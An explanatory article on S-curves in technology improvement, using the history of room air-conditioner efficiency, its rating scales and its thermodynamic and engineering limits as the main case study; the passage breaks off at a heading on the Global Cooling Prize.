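# S-curves in efficiency technologies: why improvement levels off, and what that implies for AI forecasts

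## What does it mean for a technology to improve along an S-curve?

An S-curve, also called a sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then levels off towards a ceiling. Engineers, managers and forecasters use it to describe technologies that improve quickly for some decades and then hardly at all. The curve matters to anyone who extends a trend into the future, as people now do with artificial intelligence, because it is hard to tell during the fast phase how much more a technology can improve.

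Phthalic anhydride goes into paints and soft plastics, and chemists long made it from naphthalene, the substance in old-fashioned mothballs. In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT's business school, Murray (2008) recounts how scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms tried to get more product out of the same raw material. They spent about 100 man-years on it between 1940 and 1958, and performance improved steadily. Another 70 man-years between 1958 and 1972 brought only limited progress. That works out to about 5.6 man-years per calendar year in the early period and 5 in the later one, so nearly the same annual effort produced much less improvement.

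### The logistic formula

The most common formula for an S-curve is the logistic, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population growth:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the performance at time t, for instance the light a lamp gives per watt. L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The growth rate k sets how steeply the curve climbs, and exp(x) means 2.718... raised to the power x. The inflection point, t0, is when absolute gains per year stop growing and start to shrink. At t = t0 the exponential term equals 1, so y equals L/2. On a logistic curve, yearly gains therefore peak when performance is at half its ceiling.

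How fast does y grow at any given moment? Write u for exp(−k(t − t0)), so that y/L = 1/(1 + u). Differentiating y with respect to time gives

dy/dt = kLu / (1 + u)² = k · y · u/(1 + u)

and since u/(1 + u) is the same thing as 1 − y/L,

(dy/dt) / y = k(1 − y/L).

The left-hand side is the relative growth rate, the percentage by which performance improves per year. Under pure exponential growth, it would stay at k. The logistic equation multiplies k by a factor that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as y rises from 0 to the ceiling. SOWISO's *Logistic growth*, a university course page, calls this factor a brake.

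In the table, k is 10% a year. The last column shows a pure exponential that also starts at 1% of the ceiling and keeps growing at k.

| Share of ceiling reached | Relative growth rate | With k = 10% a year | Gain per year, in percentage points of the ceiling | Years since the 1% mark | Pure exponential at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99k | 9.9% | 0.1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.90k | 9.0% | 0.9 | 24 | 11% |
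| 50% | 0.50k | 5.0% | 2.5 | 46 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.10k | 1.0% | 0.9 | 68 | 891% |

For the first 24 years the two curves are almost the same. One has reached 10% of the ceiling and the other 11%, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. This is why early logistic growth looks exponential: while y is small against L, the brake is barely on. Twenty-two years later the exponential stands at nearly twice the height of the logistic, and after another 22 it is out by a factor of ten. (Whether anyone can find the ceiling from early data is a separate and harder matter of fitting curves.)

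The yearly gain is the same at 10% of the ceiling as at 90%, so an engineer who looks only at the size of this year's improvement cannot tell whether the technology is near the start of the curve or near the end.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, identifies the logistic and Gompertz curves as the two S-curves that forecasters use most. In a Gompertz curve, the proportional growth rate falls with time, whatever level y has reached, and the inflection point, where y grows fastest, is at about 37% of the ceiling. In a logistic curve, it is at 50%, so a forecaster who expects gains to peak halfway to the ceiling has already assumed that the logistic is the right formula.

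Population growth slows as more animals compete for the same food. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) similarly describes the typical source of a sigmoid as a self-reinforcing process that weakens beyond a certain point. A technology may or may not contain such a process. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) points out that even among competing species, some patterns of interaction do not produce logistic growth. The logistic curve is applied to machine performance by analogy, so its fit should be checked case by case.

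### What stands on the axes

The vertical axis can show either performance, meaning how good a technology is, or adoption, meaning how many people own it or what share of a market it holds. Both curves are often S-shaped, and writers often confuse them. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), for example, labels the vertical axis of its diagram as technology performance, but gives adoption rate and the number of news articles about a technology as examples of what to plot. The number of homes with an air conditioner has no fixed relation to how much electricity each one draws, so sales can grow rapidly for twenty years without the machines improving.

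The adoption and performance curves also differ in how much one can know about the ceiling beforehand. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies the logistic to a new power source's share of the electricity supply, which cannot exceed 100%. Adoption also has a plausible mechanism. SKMurphy's *Chalk Talk*, a consultant's introduction to S-curves, quotes an account in which word of mouth drives the rise and obstacles such as price slow it down. Performance has no ready-made upper bound, so someone has to work out the ceiling from physics or guess it.

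The performance and adoption curves influence each other. A better product can open a market that the old one could not reach, and sales in a growing market fund more research. But one curve is not a reliable guide to the other, because a market may well be saturated while the technology still has plenty of room to improve.

The horizontal axis of an S-curve can show either time or effort. Richard Foster, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey who popularized the S-curve among managers, used effort in *Innovation* (Foster, 1986), so his curve shows the return on research rather than progress over time. He argued that work on a new technology yields little at first, because most experiments fail. Once researchers understand what they are doing and settle on a general design, they improve it quickly. As the technology nears some limit, each further gain takes more work than the one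 before.

Plotting progress against time rather than effort can change the shape of the curve. Suppose that every gain takes more work than the last, but the industry hires researchers fast enough to make up for it. Progress then levels off when plotted against effort but not when plotted against time. The reverse can happen when firms cut back their laboratories, because progress per year falls even if each researcher achieves as much as ever. Murray cites a 1992 study by Clayton Christensen, a scholar of innovation, in which the amount of data that disk drives held per unit of area grew by an average of 34% a year from 1970 to 1989. That growth was remarkably steady over time and accelerated when plotted against engineering effort, so neither plot had levelled off.

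Effort is in principle a better variable than time, but hardly anyone records it well. One of Murray's own charts, on instruments for oil drilling, counts effort in product generations of about three years each, so it effectively measures time. Murray also notes that most comparisons in drug research use spending without correcting for inflation in research costs, which makes effort appear to have grown faster than it did and progress per unit of effort look worse. The naphthalene case avoids these problems because the firms' man-years accumulated at a nearly constant rate, so the slowdown appears whether progress is plotted against time or effort.

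### Physical, engineering and economic limits

Foster's curve flattens because the technology meets a limit, which can be of at least three kinds. A physical limit is the best performance the laws of nature allow any machine to achieve at a task. An engineering limit is the best performance a given design can reach with known materials and components. An economic limit is the performance beyond which a further gain costs more than it is worth to the buyer.

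Heating a litre of water from 20 °C to boiling point requires about 0.093 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat. An ordinary electric kettle runs current through a heating element, which turns each unit of electricity into one unit of heat. However well its makers insulate it, a kettle of this design will need slightly over 0.093 kWh of electricity, which is its engineering limit. The physical limit is far lower, at about 0.011 kWh, the minimum that thermodynamics allows in a room at 20 °C. A heat pump, which collects heat from the surrounding air, could in principle reach it. The manufacturer will probably reach the economic limit before either of these. If a vacuum jacket saved a tenth of the electricity, a household that boiled a litre three times a day would save about $1.40 a year at 13 cents per kWh, so few people would pay much for the jacket.

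Writers on S-curves tend to label the top of the curve a "physical limit" without further explanation. Murray's lecture does this for early disposable diapers, although their limit was one of engineering and partly of economics. These diapers absorbed liquid in a core of fluff, so greater absorbency meant a bulkier diaper, which took up more shelf space and was clumsy on the baby. Manufacturers went past this limit from 1974, when they introduced superabsorbent polymers. Murray does tie the limits to "key architectural choices", and she recommends the curve as a tool for starting a discussion, not as a scientific reality.

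Naphthalene fits the same description. Its molecule contains more carbon than the product needs, so part of every pound is wasted. By Murray's figures, a pound of naphthalene yields about 1.2 pounds of phthalic anhydride, while a pound of orthoxylene, a rival raw material, yields 1.4. Chemists could not remove naphthalene's limit, but they could get past it by switching to orthoxylene. Until the early 1960s, orthoxylene cost around 20% more, which more than cancelled its yield advantage of about 17%. Advances in oil refining then made it more plentiful, and switching became worthwhile.

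An observer cannot tell from the levelling-off alone which kind of limit a technology has met, or whether people stopped paying for improvement. Finding out requires an independent estimate of the physical limit and a measure of performance to compare with it.

### How to measure the efficiency of a cooler

Engineers usually express the efficiency of a lamp, a motor or a power plant as the useful energy it puts out divided by the energy it takes in. The machine converts energy from one form to another and cannot create any, so its efficiency cannot exceed 100%.

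An air conditioner instead uses electricity to move existing heat from a room to the outdoors. Moving heat can take much less energy than the heat itself contains, so engineers use the coefficient of performance (COP), which is the heat removed divided by the electricity used, both in the same unit. A machine that draws 1 kilowatt of electricity and removes 3 kilowatts of heat has a COP of 3. It releases 4 kilowatts outside, 3 from the room and 1 from the socket, so a COP above 1 is consistent with conservation of energy. The COP still has a ceiling, the Carnot limit, which has to be calculated from the indoor and outdoor temperatures.

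American labels use another unit. Energy Code Ace's *Energy Efficiency Ratio (EER)*, an entry in a guide to California's energy code, defines the energy efficiency ratio as net cooling capacity in British thermal units (Btu) per hour, divided by electrical input in watts, under designated operating conditions. A Btu is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. The Washington State Legislature, in its efficiency rules, equates 1 Btu per hour with 0.2931 watts, which means that 1 watt is 3.412 Btu per hour. Hence:

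COP = EER / 3.412

A worked example in Penn State's *Air Conditioner Efficiency* has a room unit that removes 5,000 Btu of heat per hour at an EER of 8, so it draws 5,000/8 = 625 watts. Since 5,000 Btu per hour is 1,466 watts, the unit's COP is 1,466/625, or 2.3. Dividing the EER by 3.412 gives the same result. The International Energy Agency's *10 CFR § 430.32*, a summary of the US federal standard, lists minimum EERs of 9.7 to 9.8 for common sizes of room unit between October 2000 and May 2014, equivalent to COPs of about 2.8 to 2.9.

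Penn State's examples also show the economic limit in dollars. Of two air conditioners that each run 2,400 hours a year, one draws 775 watts and the other 600. Over ten years, at 12.8 cents per kWh, the 600-watt unit saves about $538 (the course page prints $532 because of a small error in one of its energy totals). A buyer who cares only about money should pay at most that much extra for it, and somewhat less if they would rather have the cash now.

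Equal increases in EER also save less and less electricity, even if each is no harder to engineer than the last. This is because electricity use is inversely proportional to EER. In another example, a unit with an EER of 6 draws 1,000 watts, and a replacement with an EER of 10 does the same work on 600, saving 400 watts. Raising the EER by another four points, to 14, would reduce the draw to 429 watts, saving only 171 more.

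## How much more efficient have air conditioners become?

The average room air conditioner sold in the United States in 2010 removed about 70% more heat per unit of electricity than the average one sold in 1972. This is the best-documented figure, but it covers only one type of machine in one country. Before 1972, there are only scattered ratings and some guesses. Decent figures exist for the years after 2010, but they use scales that cannot be converted to the old one.

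### Before 1972

*An Analysis of Efficiency Improvements In Room Air Conditioners* (O'Neal and Penson, 1988) dates the first patent application for a room air conditioner to 1931. Early models used water to carry away heat and needed extensive plumbing. Manufacturers then developed air-cooled models, which they could mass-produce and sell as household appliances. The average unit of 1936 still weighed over 450 pounds. Americans bought about 3,000 units that year, 230,000 in 1949 and more than 5 million a year at the peak in the 1970s.

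Air conditioners may not have become more efficient as they became much smaller and cheaper. The switch from water cooling to air cooling could even have made them less efficient, since tap water is usually cooler than the outside air on a hot day, and an air conditioner needs less energy to release heat into something cooler.

In 1953 Karger, Phillips and Achenbach tested an air conditioner for a military laboratory and found that its cooling per watt fell short of a federal minimum for such units (*Performance of a Development Model General Electric 3 HP Console Air Conditioner*). Their standard test used 95 °F outdoors and 80 °F indoors, as American tests still did in the 1970s, so ratings from the two periods are comparable in principle.

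The most useful early ratings come from a table in the *Guide And Data Book* (1965), an engineering handbook. The table lists eleven typical room units, with ratings from 5.9 to 7.72 Btu per watt-hour. According to a note under the table, the source was a trade newspaper of January 1962. The surviving scan shows the year as "1902", but the first patent application dates from 1931.

The simple average of the eleven units is 6.6, while the sales-weighted average for 1972 was 5.98. The difference is too small to show that efficiency declined. The simple average gives a 30,000-Btu unit the same weight as a small bedroom model, regardless of sales. The industry's certification program also let a unit draw up to 10% more power than its nameplate stated, which would reduce a nominal 6.6 to 6.0. But the table makes rapid progress in the 1960s unlikely. If efficiency had grown by 2% a year up to 1972,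 the average in 1962 would have been about 4.9, well below the worst unit listed.

*On the Efficiency of US Electricity Usage since 1900* (Ayres, Ayres and Pokrovsky, 2004) estimates efficiencies for most uses of electricity over the whole century, but it has no information on the efficiency of cooling equipment before 1972. For household air conditioners it estimates only the efficiency of the electric motor, at 70% in 1900 and 85% around 2000, and interpolates the years in between. It calls this a guess and adds that "nothing more precise can be claimed". If that guess is right, better motors raised the efficiency of the whole machine by only 21% over the century, so the rest of the machine must account for most of the 70% gain after 1972.

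### The American averages from 1972 to 2010

The continuous series comes from the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, a trade body, and appears in the *Buildings Energy Data Book* (2012). Its averages are shipment-weighted, so a very efficient model that nobody buys has no effect on them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Heating and cooling equipment efficiencies legacy system* defines a shipment-weighted average as the average efficiency of all units sold in a year, weighted by how many fall into each efficiency bin.

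| Year | Average EER | Average COP | Growth per year since previous row | Best available EER | Average as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 5.98 | 1.75 | – | – | – |
| 1980 | 7.02 | 2.06 | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1985 | 7.70 | 2.26 | 1.9% | – | – |
| 1990 | 8.73 | 2.56 | 2.5% | – | – |
| 1995 | 9.03 | 2.65 | 0.7% | 12.0 | 75% |
| 2000 | 9.30 | 2.73 | 0.6% | 11.7 | 79% |
| 2005 | 9.95 | 2.92 | 1.4% | 12.0 | 83% |
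| 2010 | 10.18 | 2.98 | 0.5% | 12.0 | 85% |

EER grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1972 to 1990 and 0.8% a year from 1990 to 2010. The power draw of a unit that removes 10,000 Btu per hour fell from 1,672 watts to 1,145 in the first period, and to 982 in the second. The second drop was smaller partly because the same gain in EER saves fewer watts when EER is already higher, and partly because EER's growth rate fell by more than half.

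The slowdown was uneven. Average efficiency rose from 9.30 to 9.75 in two years, which was most of the gain between 2000 and 2005, and then barely changed until 2004. Efficiency grew faster in 1985–1990 and in 2000–2005 than in the five years before each, and a federal minimum standard took effect in each of these faster periods.

O'Neal and Penson give the same averages for 1972 and 1985, but they also drew on the manufacturers' association, so the match is weak evidence that the averages are right. They also write that most units shipped in 1985 had an EER above 8.5. For the overall average to be 7.70, the other units would have had to average less than 6.9, so either that statement or the 1985 average is probably wrong.

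*Unitary and Room Air-Conditioners* (Christian, 1977), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report and a somewhat more independent source, put the average EER of machines then on the market at about 7.0. A straight line between the association's figures for 1972 and 1980 gives 6.6 for 1977. The two numbers should differ a little, because the report included larger units that feed air into ducts. Their closeness suggests that the association's series is roughly right for the 1970s.

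The efficiency of room air conditioners started to rise at about the time their sales began to fall. By O'Neal and Penson's count, annual sales fell from 4 million in 1979 to under 2 million in 1983 as central air conditioning spread. There is no clear evidence that efficiency rose during the decades when sales were booming, so using sales to estimate efficiency would have got the timing almost backwards.

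Two per cent a year was also modest for a household appliance. Ayres and colleagues cite figures showing that refrigerators became 94% more efficient between 1972 and 1987, while air conditioners gained about 33%. Refrigerators use much the same parts as air conditioners, but they can also gain from better insulation around the box, which a room air conditioner cannot.

### The best unit on sale

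Average efficiency can rise because engineers build better air conditioners or because buyers stop choosing the worst ones. Tracking the frontier, the most efficient unit on sale each year, helps to separate these causes.

The efficiency of the best American room units hardly changed between 1987 and 2010. O'Neal and Penson found a unit with an EER of 12.0 on sale in 1987. The *Buildings Energy Data Book* lists the best available unit at 12.0 in 1995, 11.7 from 2000 to 2004, and 12.0 from 2005 to 2010. Efficiency may have leveled off earlier, since Christian found machines rated as high as 11.6 in 1977, but that survey included ducted and possibly water-cooled equipment, so the machine rated 11.6 may not have been a room unit.

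Average air conditioner efficiency rose 13% from 1995 to 2010, while the best unit did not improve. Typical units were catching up with a model that had been on sale since the 1980s.

The most efficient air conditioner on sale did not improve for 23 years, but this doesn't show that the technology had reached its limit. Manufacturers may have been able to build a better one and doubted that anyone would pay for it.

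### Why the newer ratings cannot continue the series

An EER measures an air conditioner's efficiency at full power when it is 95 °F outside. Most summer hours are milder, and during them an ordinary air conditioner switches on and off, wasting some energy each time it starts. Regulators have therefore introduced ratings that estimate efficiency over a whole season.

American central air conditioners carry a seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER). For a machine with a single speed, the calculation is short:

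SEER = EER₈₂ × (1 − 0.5 × C)

EER₈₂ is the efficiency at 82 °F outdoors, a typical temperature for the cooling season. C measures how much efficiency the machine loses by cycling on and off, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the machine is half loaded at 82 °F. Suppose a unit has an EER of 10 at 95 °F and 12 at 82 °F. If C is 0.25, its SEER is 12 × 0.875 = 10.5. If the manufacturer improves the controls so that C drops to 0.05, the SEER rises 11% to 11.7, but the old EER test still gives 10.

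In Christian's report, seasonal efficiency averaged 8.5% below the nameplate EER in units whose fan ran continuously, and 10.2% above it in units whose fan switched off with the compressor. Two machines with the same nameplate rating of 7.0 could therefore have seasonal efficiencies of 6.4 and 7.7.

Room units in the United States are now rated by combined energy efficiency ratio (CEER), which also counts the electricity they use on standby. The federal test rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, refers to a separate calculation for single-speed units. Although EER and CEER are both in Btu per watt-hour, the difference between an EER from 2010 and a CEER from 2026 would reflect changes in the test as well as in the machines.

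China rates air conditioners by their annual performance factor (APF), which Wang and Tian (2026) describe in *Technology Options for Doubling the Energy Efficiency of Room Air Conditioners* as a weighted average for the year of performance under several standard test conditions. Nearly all Chinese units can also heat, and the APF covers both heating and cooling. Wang and Tian estimate that an APF of 6.25 is equivalent to 9.15 on an international scale for cooling, so the choice of scale can change the number for one machine by 46%.

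Even specialists mix up the ratings. Ayres and colleagues call the 1972 figure of 5.98 for room units a seasonal rating, but the manufacturers' series lists it as a plain EER.

### What the seasonal ratings do show

The scales cannot be joined, but each can show change over time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2015) lists American central units by year of manufacture, with the SEER rising from 6.0 in 1970 to 10.6 in 1996, or about 2.2% a year. The figures for individual years deserve little trust, because they rise in nearly equal steps, as if someone had drawn a straight line between a few known points. The same table lists room units at 8.3 in 1990, almost exactly midway between its values for 1985 and 1995, but the manufacturers' average for 1990 was 8.73. Ayres and colleagues also start their series for central units higher, at 6.66 in 1972, compared with Oak Ridge's 6.3 for that year.

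The average for central units is more certain at the end of the period because the law set a minimum. *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* describes a court ruling that required every new central unit to reach a SEER of 13 by January 2006, 30% above the previous minimum. If the average was about 10.6 in 1996, it must have grown by at least 2% a year over the next decade. The average efficiency of room units was growing less than half as fast. Some of the difference may come from controls that raise the SEER without raising the EER, but evidently progress did not slow for all air conditioners as it did for room units.

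Missing data can also create plateaus in tables like these. Where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had no data for a year, it copied the last available value forward or the first available one backward. On a graph, the copied values form a flat line, as if the technology had stopped improving.

The most recent evidence comes from China, which makes over 80% of the world's room air conditioners. Its manufacturers moved to inverter units, which use electronics to vary the compressor's speed so that it can run at low speed for hours instead of switching on and off. According to Wang and Tian, the efficiency of registered inverter units in a common size class rose by nearly 33% between 2008 and 2020. That is about 2.4% a year, slightly faster than American room units improved in their best period. This gain is in addition to any savings from the switch to inverters, since it compares older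 inverter units with newer ones.

The figure covers only one size class, and it is based on registered models, which may not match what people bought. For the market as a whole, Wang and Tian give an average APF of 4.2 in 2022, equivalent to 14.3 Btu per watt-hour (4.2 × 3.412). This Chinese average can't be meaningfully compared with the much lower figure for the best American window unit of 2010, because it reflects mild weather and heating as well as full-power cooling.

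Wang and Tian expect an APF of 6.25 within a decade, about 40% above today's most popular models, at roughly 10% higher cost. Efficiency would have to grow 3.4% a year, well above the pace from 2008 to 2020. A 2024 industry roadmap sets more modest targets of a 10% improvement by 2030 and another 10% by 2035.

### Is this an S-curve?

The American averages from 1972 to 2010 look like the upper part of an S-curve, but the resemblance disappears when either earlier or later years are included.

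A logistic curve's percentage growth is fastest at the start and then falls steadily. But the ratings from 1962 suggest that average efficiency was roughly flat for the ten years before 1972, and the growth rate did not fall steadily afterwards. It was 2.0% a year in the 1970s, reached 2.5% in the late 1980s, dropped below 1%, and then briefly doubled after 2000. An S-curve could still fit if it started from a floor of about 6 instead of zero, but nothing about the machine suggests such a floor, and there is too little evidence from before 1962 to test for one.

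The shipment-weighted series ends in 2010, so it cannot show whether the average American window unit has improved faster since then. Chinese inverter units improved quickly after 2008, and American central units kept improving through the years when progress in room units slowed. An analyst in 2000 who took the EER of 12.0 as the ceiling for all air conditioners would have been generalizing from one product in one market.

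The evidence better fits a less tidy history, in which efficiency made little visible progress before 1972, rose about 2% a year until 1990, and then grew slowly for two decades in American room units. Growth picked up again at least in China, but we can't tell from the ratings used there how much of that gain would appear in the old test at 95 °F.

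## How close are air conditioners to the limit set by physics?

The best room air conditioner on sale in the United States in 2010 had a COP of 3.5. At the temperatures used in the American test, the thermodynamic limit is a COP of about 36. The best unit reached roughly 10% of that limit, and the average 2010 unit reached 8%. Engineers also use lower limits that treat some features of the machine as fixed, and the best unit reached 43% of one of these.

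### The vapour-compression cycle

Heat does not flow by itself from a cool room to a hot street, so an air conditioner moves it with a refrigerant, a fluid whose boiling point depends strongly on pressure. At low pressure the refrigerant boils below room temperature, and at high pressure it condenses above the outdoor temperature. Nearly all air conditioners use this in a four-step loop called the vapour-compression cycle. The temperatures here are plausible for an ordinary unit on a hot day.

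1. In the evaporator, the indoor coil, liquid refrigerant boils at 10 °C and takes up heat from the room air that a fan blows across it.
2. The compressor squeezes the vapour, which raises its pressure and makes it hot.
3. In the condenser, the outdoor coil, the refrigerant gives off its heat to the outdoor air and turns back into liquid at 45 °C.
4. The liquid passes through the narrow opening of an expansion valve, where its pressure drops. Part of it flashes into vapour, which cools the rest to 10 °C, and the mixture returns to the evaporator.

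One of the sample units that Wang and Tian analysed removes 3,500 watts of heat from a room and draws 1,000 watts of electricity. Its COP is 3.5, the same as the best American window unit's, so it is the example from here on.

### The Carnot limit

How little electricity could any machine use for this job? Call the heat removed from the room Qc, the work put in W, and the heat released outdoors Qh. Energy is conserved, so

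Qh = Qc + W.

The second condition concerns entropy. When heat Q leaves or enters something at temperature T, it carries entropy Q/T with it, where T is in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The room, at temperature Tc, loses entropy Qc/Tc, and the outdoor air, at Th, gains Qh/Th. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the gain must be at least as large as the loss:

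(Qc + W)/Th ≥ Qc/Tc

Solving for W gives W ≥ Qc(Th − Tc)/Tc. Since the COP is Qc/W,

COP ≤ Tc/(Th − Tc).

This is the Carnot limit for cooling. Its derivation doesn't depend on the compressor or refrigerant, so it holds for every machine that uses work to pump heat between those two temperatures. Second-law efficiency is the actual COP divided by this maximum.

The American test uses temperatures of 26.7 °C indoors and 35 °C outdoors, or 299.85 and 308.15 kelvin. The limit on COP is the indoor temperature in kelvin divided by the difference between the two, 299.85/8.3, or about 36. A unit with a COP of 3.5 reaches 10% of that limit. A perfect machine would remove the same 3,500 watts of heat with 97 watts of electricity.

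The limit depends heavily on the weather, because its formula divides by the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. It falls to about 17 when it is 44 °C outdoors and rises to about 270 at 27.8 °C, the typical summer temperature behind the American seasonal rating. When it is cooler outdoors than indoors, there is no limit, because opening a window would cool the room. A percentage of the Carnot limit therefore means little unless the temperatures are stated, and dividing a seasonal rating by 36 does not give a valid percentage.

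The American averages can be compared with the limit because they come from tests at 35 °C. They rose from 5% of the limit in 1972 to 8% in 2010. If efficiency had followed a logistic curve with the physical limit as its ceiling, the factor that slows growth in the formula, 1 − y/L, would have stayed above 0.9. Growth of 2.1% a year before 1990 would then have slowed only to just under 2.1% afterwards, but it fell to 0.8%. Even with an efficiency ceiling of 8, it would have slowed only to about 1.9%. So the approach of a thermodynamic ceiling cannot explain the slowdown in American room units.

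### Where the electricity goes

The refrigerant in the example boils at 10 °C to cool a room at 26.7 °C, and it condenses at 45 °C to release heat into outside air at 35 °C. The compressor therefore has to lift heat across 35 degrees, although the room and the outside air differ by only 8.3. Using the refrigerant's temperatures in the formula gives a limit of 283.15/35, or about 8.1, and the unit reaches 43% of it.

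Both temperature gaps exist because heat exchangers have a finite size. The flow of heat through a coil is roughly

Q = U × A × ΔT

where A is the surface area, ΔT is the temperature difference between refrigerant and air, and U measures how easily heat passes through each square metre. To move the same heat with half the temperature difference, an engineer has to double the area or improve U, for instance with finer fins or faster air. Larger coils cost more, and faster air needs more fan power. A gap of zero would take an infinitely large coil.

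If both gaps were half as wide, the refrigerant would boil at about 18 °C and condense at 40 °C, raising the Carnot limit from 8.1 to 13.5. But the air conditioner would stop drying the room, because water from air at 26.7 °C and 50% relative humidity condenses only on surfaces colder than the air's dew point, about 15 °C.

Moisture also lowers the physical limit. Condensing water vapour releases heat at the dew point, and pumping heat from 15 °C to 35 °C has a Carnot limit of about 14. If a quarter of the cooling goes into removing moisture and the rest into lowering the air temperature, applying the Carnot formula to each part separately gives a combined limit of about 26. Reaching that limit would require removing moisture and cooling the air at different temperatures. An ordinary unit does both with one coil, which has to be cold enough to condense the moisture, even though a much warmer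 coil could cool the air.

| What the ceiling takes for granted | Highest COP | Least electricity for 3,500 W of cooling | Share reached at COP 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the temperatures of room and street; no moisture to remove | 36 | 97 W | 10% |
| The same, with a quarter of the load as moisture | 26 | 134 W | 13% |
| One coil at the dew point does everything | 14 | 243 W | 24% |
| Refrigerant boils at 10 °C and condenses at 45 °C | 8.1 | 433 W | 43% |

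The actual unit draws 1,000 watts. Eliminating the temperature gaps would raise its limit by a factor of about 4.5, while making everything else perfect would raise its COP by a factor of 2.3. This agrees with Wang and Tian, who call temperature differences during heat transfer the largest source of inefficiency in room air conditioners. However, some of that loss is needed to dry the air, and better coils alone would not recover it.

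The remaining losses occur in the compressor, the expansion valve, the motors and the fans. Real compressors lose energy to friction and leakage, and they heat the vapour more than an ideal one would. The compressor's motor turns some of its electricity directly into heat. At the expansion valve, the refrigerant loses pressure without doing any useful work. The vapour that forms there has already boiled, so it absorbs hardly any heat in the evaporator, but the compressor still has to compress it.

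The compressor and its motor use 80% to 90% of the electricity in Wang and Tian's breakdown. The two fans together use around 50 watts, which is 5% of the total at full power, though the report also puts their share at 10% to 20%. Both figures could be right, since the fans' share rises in mild weather, when a variable-speed compressor can slow down and draw only 150 watts while the fans keep running.

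Wang and Tian also estimated how much better parts would improve the whole machine. With the refrigerant R32, a condenser that works 10% better raised overall efficiency by about 8%, and an evaporator that works 10% better raised it by 7% to 8%, in both calculation and experiment. They calculated a gain of 13.7% from a 10% more efficient compressor but had no experiment to check it. That figure looks too high, because a compressor that does 10% more work per unit of electricity should improve the machine by about 10% at most. The result would make sense if they meant an increase of ten percentage points, from 73% to 83%.

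### Could a better refrigerant close the gap?

A refrigerant cannot change the Carnot limit between two temperatures, but it does affect how much is lost at the valve and in the compressor. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their colleagues studied how good a refrigerant could be in *A Thermodynamic Analysis of Refrigerants* (Domanski, Brown and colleagues, 2013). They described thousands of hypothetical fluids by a few thermodynamic parameters and used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates, to search for the parameter values that perform best.

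They found that a higher COP comes with a lower volumetric capacity, which is the cooling obtained from each cubic metre of vapour that the compressor draws in. This trade-off depends mainly on the fluid's critical temperature, above which no pressure can turn its vapour into liquid. A fluid with a high critical temperature loses less at the expansion valve, but its vapour is less dense in the evaporator, so the compressor must pump a larger volume to provide the same cooling. A fluid with a low critical temperature has denser vapour, which allows a more compact machine but gives a lower COP.

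The result is a boundary, known as a Pareto front, along which a designer can gain efficiency only by giving up capacity. Existing refrigerants fall below it, so both efficiency and capacity can still improve somewhat. The boundary depends on the operating temperatures and cycle design, so it is an engineering limit as defined here.

Finding a real chemical near the boundary is harder. In *Possibilities, Limits, and Tradeoffs for Refrigerants in the Vapor Compression Cycle*, McLinden, Kazakov and colleagues (2012) screened more than 56,000 compounds for climate impact, flammability, stability, toxicity and critical temperature, and were left with about 1,200 candidates. They also found that suitable changes to the cycle reduce the differences in performance between refrigerants, so engineers can partly compensate for a weaker fluid with extra hardware. Even a perfect fluid would not remove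 the temperature gaps at the two coils.

### Is the technology at 14% of its limit, or close to it?

Published claims about how close room air conditioners are to the theoretical efficiency limit seem to contradict each other. RMI (formerly the Rocky Mountain Institute), an American clean-energy nonprofit, writes in *Revolutionizing the Air Conditioner Industry to Solve the Cooling Challenge* that the best units have achieved only about 14% of the limit. RMI's *The AC Industry Conundrum* puts the most commonly sold units at 6–8% and notes that lamps and solar cells have come much closer to their own limits. But Wang and Tian, in their 2026 report for the appliance-efficiency organization CLASP, write that the single refrigeration cycle is "close to the theoretical efficiency limit".

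RMI's ceiling is almost certainly the Carnot limit between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Slides presented at a World Bank (2018) workshop contain the 14% figure and also model a very efficient American unit with a COP of 5.4. International tests use 27 °C indoors and 35 °C outdoors, which gives a Carnot limit of 37.5, and 5.4 is 14.4% of that. The 6–8% range for common units also fits, since it implies a COP of 2.3 to 3.0, about what ordinary machines achieve at full power. The American unit's SEER of 33 converts to a seasonal COP of 9.7, and dividing that by 37.5 would wrongly give 26%.

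Wang and Tian attach no number to their remark, but they cannot mean RMI's ceiling, which is about ten times the COP of their own sample unit. Elsewhere they describe estimating the theoretical maximum from an ideal refrigeration cycle, which takes the refrigerant's temperatures as given and allows for the loss at the valve. Their sample unit would reach a higher percentage of that maximum than the 43% in the table, but would still fall some way short of it.

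The remark better fits a third kind of ceiling, the best performance engineers could reach if they ignored cost but accepted unavoidable losses. Paoli and Cullen (2019) estimated this ceiling in *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*. For coolers, they assumed an evaporator only 3 to 6 degrees colder than the room, a compressor 80 to 85% as efficient as an ideal one, and no increase in the machine's size per unit of cooling. For space cooling, this gives a seasonal efficiency of 9 to 11 on the European scale, compared with 8.5 for the best model on sale and 5.5 to 8.5 for the equipment in use.

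By this measure, the best machine has already reached 77% to 94% of its limit, but the estimate depends on the assumptions. Paoli and Cullen describe a trade-off between efficiency and power density, so a bulkier machine could have a higher limit. A machine that also has to dry the air would probably fall short of the limit of 9 to 11, because a coil only 3 to 6 degrees below room temperature would remove almost no moisture from a room at 50% humidity.

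Even on this reading, "close" is a strong word for the typical product. Much of the 40% gain that Wang and Tian expect within a decade would come from better coils, compressors and controls. They say that two-stage compression, with vapour from the expansion valve fed in between the stages, raises the COP by 10% to 15% in hot weather. Their remark is most plausible if it refers to the basic layout, which designers can do little to rearrange without adding a stage.

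Both claims can therefore be true. An air conditioner can reach 14% of the efficiency that physics allows and 80% or more of what engineers think they can achieve in the same space.

### What the Global Cooling Prize measured

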